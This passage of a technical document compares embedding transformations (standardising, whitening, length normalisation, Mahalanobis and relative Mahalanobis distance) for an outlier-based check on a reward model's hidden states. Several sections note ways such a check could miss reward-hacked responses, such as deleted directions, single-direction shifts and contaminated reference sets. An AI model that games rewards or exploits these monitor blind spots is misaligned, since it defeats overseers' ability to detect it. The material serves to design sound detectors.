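Centring leaves Euclidean distances and the covariance unchanged, but changes cosines and lengths. B and C have lengths of 70 and 50.2 before centring, and 20 and 5 after it. Removing the mean offset also removes any signal in the original lengths, such as the one that separated familiar from unfamiliar images in Sun, Ming and colleagues' experiments.

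Standardising also divides each coordinate $i$ by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ in the reference set:

$$h_i \mapsto \frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

B becomes (2, 0) and C becomes (0, 5). Every coordinate now contributes equally to the average squared distance. This is how standardising improved the match with human word-similarity ratings in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests. Standardising doesn't change the correlations between coordinates.

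Standardising discards the relative size of the coordinates. A coordinate that barely varies then counts as much as any other, even if its variation is only rounding error. In bfloat16, neighbouring values around 50 are 0.25 apart, so a coordinate that always stays close to 50 may vary mainly because of rounding.

### Length normalisation

Length normalisation divides a hidden state by its length:

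$$h \mapsto \frac{h}{\|h\|}.$$

Length normalisation keeps a vector's direction, and therefore the uncentred cosine, but permanently discards its length. B becomes (1, 0), as does every other point on the positive half of the first axis. C becomes (0.995, 0.0995). Length normalisation doesn't remove an offset or a rogue dimension, and in this example they almost entirely determine the remaining direction.

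Length normalisation does help if the similarity score is a dot product, which grows with vector length. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, tested eight search models on collections of millions of documents, to which they added 50 documents optimised to match many queries. With Contriever, which ranks documents by dot product, at least one of the added documents reached the top 20 for 89% to 99.5% of queries, depending on the collection. The highest figure for any other model was 55%. The paper links Contriever's weakness to its scoring, because documents with longer vectors can get higher scores. A reliability check that used dot products could have the same weakness.

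### Whitening

Whitening multiplies the centred hidden state by a matrix $W$, chosen so that the reference set has no correlations and a variance of 1 in every direction. As Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, explain, $W$ has this effect if

$$W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Infinitely many matrices satisfy the condition. The two most common choices use the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which form the columns of $U$, and the eigenvalues, which form the diagonal of $\Lambda$:

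$$W_{\text{PCA}} = \Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top, \qquad W_{\text{ZCA}} = U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top.$$

PCA whitening rotates the cloud of embeddings so that its principal axes line up with the coordinate axes, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Zero-phase component analysis (ZCA) whitening does the same and then rotates the cloud back.

The choice between them has no effect on distances. For any two hidden states $a$ and $b$,

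$$\|W(a-b)\|^2 = (a-b)^\top W^\top W (a-b) = (a-b)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-b),$$

which depends on $\Sigma$ but not on the particular $W$. Cosines don't depend on it either. If $b$ is the reference mean, the formula gives the squared Mahalanobis distance. Standardising before whitening also leaves these distances unchanged, because whitening removes any earlier rescaling of the coordinates.

The choice of whitening method does affect individual coordinates. Kessy and colleagues prove that ZCA keeps the vectors closer to the centred originals than any other whitening method. PCA whitening sorts the new coordinates by their variance before rescaling, so it is the natural choice for a developer who wants to keep only the first few hundred.

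Whitening discards the differences in variance between principal components. In Qwen3-8B, for example, it would cut the two dominant components' share of the average squared distance from 98% to about 0.05%, which should make a change of language easier to detect. But if the low-variance components are mostly noise, whitening amplifies that noise.

Whitening can erase the differences in distance between reference points when the reference set is small. With three points in a plane, it turns any triangle into an equilateral one. Similarly, if the reference set has no more points than coordinates, whitening within the directions they span usually makes all the reference points equally far apart. The distances then no longer show which reference responses resemble each other. A somewhat larger reference set has the same problem to a lesser degree.

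### Removing the top components and softening

Another option is to delete the directions with the most variance. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, centre the vectors and then remove the top $D$ principal components $u_1, \dots, u_D$:

$$h \mapsto (h-\mu) - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \big(u_i \cdot (h-\mu)\big)\,u_i.$$

They tested this on word2vec, GloVe and similar methods. The mean's length was between a sixth and a half of the average vector length, and after centring, much of what remained lay in about 8 of 300 directions. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting $D$, the number of top components to remove, to about a hundredth of the number of coordinates. Removing two or three components improved agreement with human ratings of word similarity in 13 of 14 comparisons. The top components largely reflected how frequent each word was, which carries little information about its meaning.

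Deletion is riskier for a reliability check. In the example, it moves B exactly onto the mean, and it would do the same to a point 100 standard deviations from the mean along the first coordinate. For hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, following the rule of thumb would mean deleting about 41 directions, and the check would miss any reward hacking that moved a response only along those directions.

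Softened whitening is less drastic. It adds a constant $\varepsilon > 0$ to every eigenvalue:

$$W_\varepsilon = U(\Lambda + \varepsilon I)^{-1/2}U^\top.$$

This divides a direction with variance $\lambda$ by $\sqrt{\lambda+\varepsilon}$. If $\lambda$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$, this is almost the same as full whitening. If $\lambda$ is much smaller, the divisor is close to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which limits how much low-variance directions are amplified. If $\varepsilon$ is very large, the divisor is nearly the same for all directions, so distances are nearly proportional to the original Euclidean ones.

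In the example, the softened distances from the mean are

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{100+\varepsilon}} \text{ for B} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{5}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon}} \text{ for C}.$$

They are equal at $\varepsilon = 5.6$. Below that value C looks stranger, and above it B does.

*Isotropy Matters* (2024) tested softened ZCA whitening on code search, which means matching code to descriptions. Models without task-specific training did best with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 or 0.01, which left their IsoScores between 0.2 and 0.8. A fine-tuned version of CodeBERT did best at 0.0001, which made its embeddings almost perfectly isotropic. These values don't carry over to other models, because $\varepsilon$ is in units of variance. Hidden states ten times as long need an $\varepsilon$ a hundred times as large for the same effect. Setting $\varepsilon$ to a fraction of the average eigenvalue avoids this.

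### The order of length normalisation and whitening

Length normalisation before whitening discards the raw length. B becomes (1, 0), so its extra 20 units along the first axis are lost before whitening scales that axis by its usual spread. C still stands out because its second coordinate is now 0.0995, while that coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.02 in the normalised reference set. The next section discusses the length-normalised Mahalanobis scores that this order produces.

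Length normalisation after whitening discards the distance from the mean instead. B becomes (1, 0) and C becomes (0, 1). A reference point at (51, 0), a tenth of a standard deviation from the mean, also becomes (1, 0), so B matches it exactly. A point at (1050, 0), 100 standard deviations from the mean, would match it exactly too.

Comparing whitened hidden states by cosine has the same effect, since the cosine divides by both lengths. Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, added length normalisation after whitening and got identical results, as expected with a cosine score. A developer who whitens and then uses cosines is therefore no longer measuring Mahalanobis distance, perhaps without noticing.

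### When standardising is enough

Standardising and whitening give the same distances if the coordinates are uncorrelated, as in the example. They give similar results if a few rogue dimensions cause most of the distortion and the other coordinates are weakly correlated.

Standardising fails when the dominant direction mixes many coordinates. In the earlier example of two coordinates with variance 5 and covariance 4, standardising divides both by the same number, so the cloud stays just as stretched. A developer can check for this by standardising the reference set and recomputing its spectrum. If a few directions still hold most of the variance, the distortion lies along mixed directions and standardising isn't enough.

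Standardising needs much less data than whitening. With 4,096 coordinates, it requires estimating 4,096 standard deviations, while whitening requires estimating about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances. Standardising also keeps the coordinates separate. *Fusion Embedding* (2026), a system that places text, images, video and audio in one space, uses standardising for this reason. Users can shorten its vectors to the first few hundred coordinates, and full whitening would mix those with the rest.

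The system's text vectors come from a frozen language model and had an average cosine of 0.946. Standardising them before training the audio part to match them raised recall in the top ten results from 47.5% to 59.0%. Using the language model's own prompt format instead lowered the average cosine to between 0.61 and 0.64 and raised recall to 59.3%, about as much as standardising did. Doing both raised recall to 62.6%.

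### Evidence for removing anisotropy

The best-known support for whitening comes from *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval* (Su, Cao and colleagues, 2021), which applied PCA whitening to BERT's sentence vectors and compared their cosine similarities with human similarity ratings. On the STS-B dataset, the rank correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.68 when the mean and covariance were estimated from a separate collection of sentences, and to 0.71 when they were estimated from the dataset's own sentences. Keeping only 256 of the 768 whitened coordinates worked about as well. On the SICK-R dataset, the correlation fell from 0.638 to 0.636 with the separate collection and to 0.606 with the dataset's own sentences.

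The gain from using the dataset's own sentences doesn't carry over to a reliability check. If the reference set included responses from the policy under training, any hacked ones would shift the mean towards themselves and increase the variance in their direction, making them look more familiar.

The benefit also depends on the model. *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025) found that whitening improved dot-product search for anisotropic embeddings. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) tested eight models on sentence similarity in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*. Whitening helped BERT and LLaMA, but it hurt an OpenAI embedding model and didn't help models fine-tuned to compare sentences. Forooghi et al. suspect that whitening works only before fine-tuning. Reward models are also fine-tuned, but on preferences, which may change the geometry differently.

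A more recent use is choosing training data. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, had two million training examples and kept those whose hidden states were closest, by cosine, to examples of the target tasks. The hidden states came from the last layer of Llama-2-7B. They then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on the selection and averaged its accuracy over four benchmarks:

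| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All two million examples | 83.25% |
| Random 3.5% | 82.58% |
| 3.5% selected with raw hidden states | 82.60% |
| 3.5% selected with whitened hidden states | 83.96% |

Selecting data with raw hidden states was no better than chance, but with whitening, the selected 3.5% of the data was more useful than the full dataset. The gain may not come entirely from whitening, because the method also cut the 4,096 coordinates to 512 or 1,024. In a separate test, performance peaked at 768 coordinates, which suggests that dropping much of the tail helped.

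The closest of these tests to a reliability check comes from Ievtushenko and colleagues, who tried to detect unfamiliar code. They used 8,065 pairs of vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. The unfamiliar functions had new patterns of repair, came from projects absent from the training data, or had vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024. With a cosine-based nearest-neighbour score, the best AUROC across many combinations of layer, model variant and $k$ was 71.0% for CodeBERT's raw hidden states and 73.9% for whitened ones. Averaged over all combinations, whitening raised the AUROC from 57.6% to 61.3%.

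The best score used only the nearest neighbour. At $k = 10$ the best AUROC was 67.6%, and at $k = 100$ it was 59.8%, so using a larger $k$ to protect against hubs would have lowered AUROC here. A Mahalanobis distance that ignored correlations reached only 54.7%. Ievtushenko and colleagues attribute this to the many separate clusters in code, which a single Gaussian describes badly. The baseline also used raw hidden states, so the comparison doesn't show how well a full Mahalanobis distance would have performed.

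They also tested whether distance predicts errors. A fine-tuned CodeBERT correctly classified 83.4% of the tenth of functions closest to the training data and 47.9% of the farthest tenth, where guessing would give 50%. But distance had an AUROC of just 59.3% for detecting individual errors. The functions from 2024 were the farthest away on average, yet the classifier did better on them (57.4%) than on functions from new projects (51.7%).

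### Evidence against removing anisotropy

*On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) tested several methods of making a model's vectors more isotropic during training and found little evidence that they help. On a language-understanding benchmark, only two of 100 comparisons showed a significant improvement over the ordinary model, fewer than chance alone would typically produce. In German-to-English translation, the quality score fell from 22.8 to 16.3 with the method that increased isotropy the most.

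Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, went further and trained models to be less isotropic, using a version of IsoScore that is reliable on small samples. Across three language models and nine tasks, lower isotropy tended to improve performance, and higher isotropy hurt it in nearly all cases. Both papers changed the network, so their results give little evidence about transforming an already computed hidden state to measure a distance.

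Whitening finished vectors can cause trouble too. Forooghi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on sentence vectors before and after whitening, and accuracy fell in 55 of 56 combinations of model and dataset. These are the averages over seven datasets for three of the models:

| Model | Coordinates | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| OpenAI embedding model | 1,536 | 84.5% | 77.3% |
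| LLaMA2 | 4,096 | 81.4% | 66.4% |

In principle, a linear classifier can undo any whitening that keeps all directions, so the labels should still be recoverable. Whitening more likely hurt the classifiers because it amplified noise and they had few sentences to learn from. The datasets had between 1,513 and 10,664 sentences, and performance fell most for the models with the most coordinates. This fits the triangle example, and a reliability check with a small reference set would have the same risk.

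The theoretical objection is that isotropy conflicts with clusters. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, measured clustering with the silhouette score, which is near 1 if points are much closer to others with their own label than to those with any other. They adjusted word and sentence vectors to make a linear classifier more accurate on four tasks. As training went on, the silhouette score rose and IsoScore fell, and the correlations between them ranged from −0.81 to −0.98.

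Their conclusion that a set of points can't be isotropic and also have well-defined clusters is too strong. Four equally large, tight, round clusters at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have the same variance in both directions and no correlation, so their IsoScore is 1. But the conflict is real if there are far fewer clusters than coordinates. If $K$ clusters shrink to single points, they span at most $K-1$ directions, so the effective rank is at most $K-1$. With two such clusters, IsoScore falls to 0.

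In a reliability check, whitening can therefore hide the gaps between clusters. Suppose a reference set has 100 coordinates and two clusters of equal size, with means 20 apart along the first coordinate and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction within each cluster. Two points from different clusters are typically 24.5 apart, compared with 14.1 for two points from the same cluster. Whitening divides the first coordinate by about 10, and the distances become 14.2 and 14.1. A strange response halfway between the clusters would then look almost as familiar as any other. Whitening with the covariance within the clusters, rather than the overall covariance, avoids this. In this example the variance within each cluster is already 1 in every direction, so the distances don't change.

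Whitening can also make neighbour lists less stable. *Embeddings of Nation-Level Social Networks* (2026) examined vectors that represent people by their social ties. For random pairs of people, the cosines before and after whitening had a correlation of only 0.70. From one year to the next, people kept 30–35% of their nearest neighbours without whitening but only 5–7% with it. The paper presents this turnover as a sign of real social change, but amplified noise would have a similar effect.

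Mickus and Attieh suggest that the evidence is so divided because similarity ratings and search need fine gradations between vectors, which clusters disrupt, while classification benefits from clusters. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) also notes that the best degree of isotropy may depend on the task. A nearest-neighbour score needs both fine gradations and clusters, because it has to rank distances within a kind of response and detect when a response belongs to no known kind.

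### Average cosine and robustness in search

Li and colleagues also examined whether anisotropy makes search models fragile by altering queries in several ways and measuring how much the search results got worse. Across seven models, those with a higher average cosine between documents lost more quality. On two datasets, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.92 for misspellings, and 0.85 and 0.97 for synonyms. The correlations were weaker on a third dataset, and IsoScore showed no consistent pattern on any of the three.

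Seven models is a small sample, and they differ in much more than their geometry. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small Qwen3 search model with a penalty on the average cosine. On one dataset, the penalty lowered the average cosine from 0.80 to 0.14 without changing search quality, but the model didn't become consistently more robust to altered queries. So a high average cosine may be a useful warning sign of fragility without causing it.

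Rudman and Eickhoff found that a similar penalty moved the mean of the hidden states but did not change their isotropy in the covariance sense. If the same happened in the Qwen3 model, centring the finished vectors would have achieved most of what its penalty did, without any training.

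## What the Mahalanobis distance measures

P. C. Mahalanobis introduced the Mahalanobis distance in 1936, and it is still a standard way to find outliers. Miao and colleagues use it to compare reward-hacked responses with responses from before reinforcement learning. The distance measures each direction in units of the reference data's spread along that direction, so every direction counts equally and a rogue dimension can't dominate. The drawback is that most of the distance comes from directions in which hidden states barely vary.

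### The formula and its invariance

For a reference set with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a hidden state $h$ is

$$D^2(h) = (h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu) = \|W(h-\mu)\|^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\big(u_j\cdot(h-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Zozoulenko, Cass and Gonon (2024) give these three equivalent forms in *Infinite-dimensional Mahalanobis Distance with Applications to Kernelized Novelty Detection*. The second is the squared Euclidean distance from the mean after whitening, and it equals the first because $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$. The third divides the squared deviation along each eigenvector $u_j$ of $\Sigma$ by the variance $\lambda_j$ in that direction.

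No invertible linear rescaling changes this distance. Suppose a developer replaces every hidden state $h$ with $Ah + b$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. The mean becomes $A\mu + b$ and the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, so the new squared distance is

$$\big(A(h-\mu)\big)^\top\big(A\Sigma A^\top\big)^{-1}A(h-\mu) = (h-\mu)^\top A^\top (A^\top)^{-1}\Sigma^{-1}A^{-1}A\,(h-\mu) = D^2(h).$$

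Standardising is the special case in which $A$ is diagonal with entries $1/\sigma_i$, so doing it first does not change a full Mahalanobis distance. The learned gains of a final normalisation layer also form a diagonal matrix. If none of them is zero, applying them leaves the distance unchanged, so a rogue dimension that the gains create has no effect on it. Zozoulenko and colleagues prove the same invariance in infinite-dimensional spaces, where earlier work had shown it only for rotations and similar length-preserving maps.

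The proof requires $\Sigma$ to be invertible, so the reference responses must vary in every direction, which takes more responses than coordinates. With few responses, the estimated covariance also understates the spread in the directions of least variance, so new responses of the same kind get larger distances than the reference responses do.

### Adding a constant or dropping components

Developers often avoid inverting tiny eigenvalues by adding a constant $\varepsilon$ to all of them, as in softened whitening. This breaks the invariance. After a rescaling by $A$, the softened covariance is $A\Sigma A^\top + \varepsilon I$, but the proof requires $A\Sigma A^\top + \varepsilon AA^\top$. The two are equal only if $AA^\top = I$, which means $A$ is a rotation or reflection.

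Standardising does matter once the covariance is softened. In the earlier example, softening made response B look stranger than response C once $\varepsilon$ exceeded 5.6. If the developer standardises first, the softened distances are $2/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon}$ for B and $5/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon}$ for C, so C looks stranger whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

Softening also restores some of the influence of rogue dimensions. A direction with variance $\lambda$ now contributes $\lambda/(\lambda+\varepsilon)$ on average. For example, if one of 4,000 uncorrelated coordinates has a variance of 10,000 and the others have a variance of 1, the average eigenvalue is 3.5. With $\varepsilon$ set to that value, the rogue dimension contributes almost 1 and each of the others contributes 0.22, so it counts 4.5 times as much as any other coordinate. The rogue dimension also raises $\varepsilon$, which would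 be 1 without it.

That is still a small share of a sum over 4,000 coordinates. Dropping components has a much larger effect. If the developer keeps only the ten directions with the most variance, the rogue dimension is one of them and contributes a tenth of the average squared distance instead of one part in 4,000.

The choice of directions also depends on the units. Measured along only the top component, B is 2 from the mean and C is 0. Multiplying the second coordinate by 100 makes it the top component, and the distances change to 0 for B and 5 for C. The full Mahalanobis distances are 2 and 5 either way.

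Zozoulenko and colleagues use a different regularisation, in which a direction with variance $\lambda$ contributes $\lambda^2/(\lambda+\alpha)^2$ on average, for a constant $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, a direction with a variance of 0.01 contributes about 0.0001, compared with 0.01 under ordinary softening with $\varepsilon = 1$. This regularisation therefore suppresses low-variance directions more strongly, but it also depends on the units. With any of these variants, standardising first is an easy precaution against single rogue coordinates.

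### Every direction contributes equally

The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the average squared deviation of the reference set along $u_j$. Dividing by $\lambda_j$ makes the average of each term in the sum exactly 1, so the whole squared distance averages $d$. The shares of the $k$ leading directions before and after whitening are therefore

$$\frac{\sum_{j\le k}\lambda_j}{\sum_{j\le d}\lambda_j} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{k}{d}.$$

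This holds for any distribution, Gaussian or not. In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) measured how large the change is in image and caption encoders, networks that turn a picture or its description into one vector. They used 5,000 captioned photographs from the COCO collection and set the size of the head to the effective rank.

| Encoder and input | Coordinates | Directions in the head | Head's share before whitening | Head's share after |
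|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, images | 768 | 95 | 66% | 12% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, captions | 768 | 67 | 69% | 9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, images | 512 | 68 | 67% | 13% |
| SigLIP, images | 768 | 73 | 66% | 10% |
| DINOv2, images | 768 | 205 | 69% | 27% |

The head contains most of what distinguishes one image from another, but the tail supplies most of the Mahalanobis distance because it has more directions.

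For a Gaussian reference set with 4,096 coordinates, the squared distance averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. If a response is 10 standard deviations out along the leading direction and ordinary in all others, its squared distance is about 99 above average, which is barely more than the normal variation between familiar responses. If a response deviates 5% more than usual in every direction, its squared distance is about 420 above average. The full distance is therefore far more sensitive to a slight excess spread over thousands of directions than to an extreme value in one. If reward hacking mainly moved responses along a single direction, this distance could easily miss it.

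*Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) states that as the leading components' share of the variance approaches 100%, an observation's Mahalanobis distance tends to the distance computed from the remaining components alone. This makes sense for a fixed new observation, because its deviation in the remaining components is divided by ever smaller variances. It can't hold on average for the reference set, where the $k$ leading components always contribute $k$ to the mean squared distance.

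### Head, tail and unfamiliar images

Losing the head would matter little if unfamiliar inputs stood out in the tail. Ahnouch and Elaachak tested this with two encoders. They estimated the mean and covariance from 2,500 images in one collection, then tried to distinguish other images in that collection from images in five other collections. The collections included pets, flowers, textures and house numbers. The table gives the average AUROC.

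| Score | CLIP ViT-B/32, COCO familiar | CLIP ViT-B/32, CIFAR-100 familiar | DINOv2, COCO familiar | DINOv2, CIFAR-100 familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Mahalanobis distance | 89.5% | 94.7% | 97.4% | 90.7% |
| Tail only | 89.6% | 94.9% | 97.3% | 91.6% |
| Head only | 41.4% | 80.1% | 16.7% | 21.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance after length normalisation | 85.3% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 95.4% |
| Nearest neighbours by cosine | 68.8% | 89.5% | 95.7% | 93.9% |

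The tail alone came within a percentage point of the full distance in all four settings. The head alone was worse than chance in three of them, because the unfamiliar images lay closer to the mean along the head directions than the familiar ones did. A plausible reason is that these directions describe how familiar images differ from each other, and unfamiliar images show little of those features. The head still carries information, since an AUROC of 16.7% becomes 83.3% if small values count as strange, but with the Mahalanobis distance only large values do.

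Ahnouch and Elaachak explain the tail's success by a scale that all its directions share. In some images the deviations are larger than usual in the whole tail at once, and in others they are smaller. If the tail has $m$ directions and the squared deviations of each image are multiplied by a factor with mean 1 and variance $V$, the variance of the tail's total, relative to the Gaussian case, is

$$1 + V\left(1+\frac{m}{2}\right).$$

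Independent fluctuations in hundreds of directions mostly cancel, but fluctuations in a shared factor don't. For CLIP ViT-L/14 images, $m$ is 673 and the measured ratio is 42.5, which requires $V = 0.123$, or a factor that typically varies by about 35%. When the tail was split into two halves as a check, the halves' totals had a correlation of 0.76, compared with −0.08 in artificial Gaussian data with the same covariance.

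This shared factor seems to reflect how unusual an image's content is. The whitened distance from the mean had an average rank correlation of 0.80 with the distance to the 20 nearest neighbours. Six encoders also ranked the same images similarly, with an average correlation of 0.62. The distance was almost unrelated to visual complexity, measured by compressed file size.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that the low-variance components of an image classifier's features were useful for detecting anomalies, though they were little use for classification. The nine leading components held about 70% of the variance and were enough to classify images with 94.1% accuracy, while the other 503 reached only 20.5%. But the 503 were better at detecting photographs of house numbers, which the classifier had not been trained on, with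 an AUROC of 94.1% compared with 88.1% for the leading nine. The full Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 93.9%, and the Euclidean distance from the mean had 89.3%.

The tail doesn't always help detection. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, studied unfamiliar images that closely resembled the familiar ones, using the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 collections of small photographs. The familiar and unfamiliar images differed in the 120 leading directions but looked alike in the rest. The many remaining directions masked the difference, and the AUROC was only 75%.

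For example, suppose the squared distance is 30 higher for unfamiliar responses, and the whole difference comes from ten of 4,096 directions. If the reference set is Gaussian, the sum over those ten directions has a standard deviation of 4.5 among familiar responses, so a difference of 30 is large. The sum over all 4,096 directions has a standard deviation of 91, so the same difference is only a third of a standard deviation.

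Whether the tail helps detect unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on how those inputs differ from familiar ones. All of these results come from image and caption encoders, so they don't show which case applies to reward models. Reward-hacked responses are usually fluent text that answers the same prompts as familiar responses, so they are more like Ren and colleagues' images than like a photograph of a house number among photographs of animals.

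### Why chi-squared thresholds fail

If the reference set is Gaussian, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of $d$ squared independent standard normal variables. A developer could then look up a threshold in a table. With 768 coordinates, 1% of familiar inputs should have a squared distance above 862.

For CLIP ViT-L/14, Ahnouch and Elaachak found that 31% of images and 33% of captions exceeded the nominal 1% threshold. Using the nominal 0.1% threshold hardly helped, since 26.5% of images still exceeded it. The shared factor in the tail is again the reason, because it made the distances of images vary about six times as much as those of Gaussian points.

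Even if every whitened coordinate were normal, the squared distance might not follow a chi-squared distribution, because the squared coordinates can still be correlated. The usual argument for the Gaussian assumption is that each coordinate looks normal on its own, but that depends on the sample size. In groups of 250 images, 98.7% of the coordinates passed a standard test of normality. With all 5,000 images in one group, only 26.4% passed, compared with 96.4% for truly Gaussian data.

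Rankings are much more robust than thresholds. A ranking is right as long as a larger distance still means a lower density. If the whitened cloud is equally dense in all directions, its density at distance $r$ from the mean is proportional to

$$\frac{p(r)}{r^{d-1}},$$

where $p$ is the density of the distances themselves. With 768 coordinates, moving from $r = 27$ to $r = 28$ increases the denominator about a trillionfold. The density therefore falls unless $p$ rises by as much, and the measured $p$ came nowhere near that. The order is the same as for a Gaussian even though the distances have the wrong distribution.

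Real embeddings are not equally dense in all directions, so the ranking is only approximately right. When Ahnouch and Elaachak let the distribution of distances depend on one direction, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.84 for images and 0.95 for captions. Of the 1% of images that the old ranking flagged, the new one still flagged 60%.

Their repair replaces the theoretical distribution of distances with an estimate $\hat p$ from measured ones:

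$$s(h) = -\log \hat p(r) + (d-1)\log r, \qquad r = D(h).$$

This needs a density estimate in one dimension instead of 768. The nominal 1% threshold then flagged 1.0% of images and 1.1% of captions. These rates were almost bound to be close to 1%, because the thresholds were checked against the same measured distribution used to set them. A developer who needs only a threshold can skip the formula and set the threshold from familiar responses, as with the nearest-neighbour score, provided that the mean and covariance come from other responses.

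Even after recalibration, a threshold can flag some kinds of input more often than others. A single 1% threshold flagged 3.65% of images that pointed away from the leading axis and none of those aligned with it. A recalibrated check can also miss many unfamiliar inputs. With DINOv2 and COCO, a threshold set to flag 1% of familiar images caught only 61% of the unfamiliar ones, even though the AUROC was 97.4%.

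The CLIP measurements imply that $D^2$ has a standard deviation of roughly 215 among familiar images, compared with the 39 that the Gaussian model predicts. A penalty weight $\lambda$ based on the Gaussian model would penalise ordinary variation more than five times as strongly as intended. The same problem could affect the chi-squared test on reward-hacked responses discussed later.

### Length normalisation before the Mahalanobis distance

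In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) propose dividing every vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance. They tested 44 image classifiers on five collections of unfamiliar images. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 42.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average. Dividing by length first lowered this to 34.9%.

Length normalisation helps when vector lengths vary more than the Gaussian model predicts. In one such classifier, SwinV2-B, long vectors had large Mahalanobis distances whether or not the image was familiar, and unfamiliar images with short vectors passed as familiar. Normalising the lengths cut its error rate from 41.6% to 26.7%. Plain-coloured and other simple artificial images, which should be easy to detect, often produce short vectors too. In 17 tests with such images, the ordinary distance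 failed 5, 10 and 14 on three models, while the normalised distance failed none. Normalisation didn't help in three of the 44 models, two of which came from a training recipe that already produced lengths close to the Gaussian prediction.

Results were more mixed in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), which compared 22 scores on smaller image collections. Length normalisation improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of cases for a convolutional network and 61% for a vision transformer, but the normalised distance was rarely among the best scores. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the normalised distance was the best score in 34% of cases, compared with 6% for the ordinary version.

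In Ahnouch and Elaachak's 2026 tests, length normalisation raised the AUROC from 90.7% to 95.4% for DINOv2 with CIFAR-100, lowered it from 89.5% to 85.3% for CLIP with COCO, and barely changed it in the other two settings. Among familiar images, the scores with and without normalisation had a correlation of 0.99, so normalisation didn't remove the shared factor in the tail. Ahnouch and Elaachak attribute the improvement to a difference in raw length between the familiar and unfamiliar images.

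Length normalisation divides each vector by its own length, so it isn't a linear map and the invariance proof doesn't cover it. It can also spread variation in a rogue dimension to other coordinates. The vectors (50, 5) and (70, 5) have the same second coordinate, but after length normalisation it is 0.0995 in one and 0.0712 in the other. Standardising the coordinates before length normalisation would change the resulting Mahalanobis distance, although it has no effect on the distance without length normalisation. Length normalisation would offer little benefit in a reward model whose hidden states already have similar lengths, which a developer can check in the reference set.

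### The relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues proposed a different fix for the uninformative directions that drowned out the signal in their experiment. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second squared distance:

$$R(h) = D^2(h) - D_0^2(h).$$

Here $D_0$ uses the mean and covariance of a broader background set. In their classifiers, $D$ is the distance to the nearest class mean, with one covariance for all classes, and the background is the whole training set without class labels. Up to an additive constant, $R$ is twice the logarithm of the ratio of $h$'s density under the background Gaussian to its density under the reference Gaussian. A direction with the same mean and variance in both sets adds the same amount to both distances, so its contribution cancels in $R$.

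In a simulation where only one direction was informative, this raised the AUROC from 83% to 100%. On the CIFAR images it rose from 75% to 81%. For detecting unknown types of user request with a BERT model without task-specific training, it rose from 75.5% to 92.0%. After fine-tuning on the task, however, the ordinary distance reached 97.9% and the relative distance 97.6%. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes most directions informative, which leaves little to cancel.

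The relative Mahalanobis distance also helped only slightly across Müller and Hein's 44 classifiers, lowering the average rate of wrongly accepted images from 42.5% to 41.8%. With length normalisation, it did worse than the ordinary distance, at 38.9% against 34.9%.

A reward model has no classes, so the developer would have to choose a background set, such as general web text or responses from many other models. Rescaling both sets in the same way changes neither distance, so $R$ stays the same. But if a direction has the same mean and variance in both sets, the subtraction cancels that direction's contribution, and a response 20 standard deviations out along it gets no extra score. The relative distance is therefore better suited to detecting subtle differences than garbled text unlike anything in either set.

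### Token-level scores in language models

Tests on language models usually measure how well the distance identifies wrong or poor answers. This is harder than identifying unfamiliar ones, but closer to the purpose of a reliability check. Vashurin and colleagues used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is based on how much the average quality rises as one discards the most uncertain answers. A PRR of 1 is ideal, 0 is no better than discarding at random, and negative values are worse than random.

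Their Mahalanobis scores used one vector per answer. Across two models and seven tasks, the PRR was 0.12 for answers of one or two characters and between −0.48 and −0.11 for longer ones. The relative version stayed between −0.14 and 0.14. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer had a PRR of 0.26 to 0.71.

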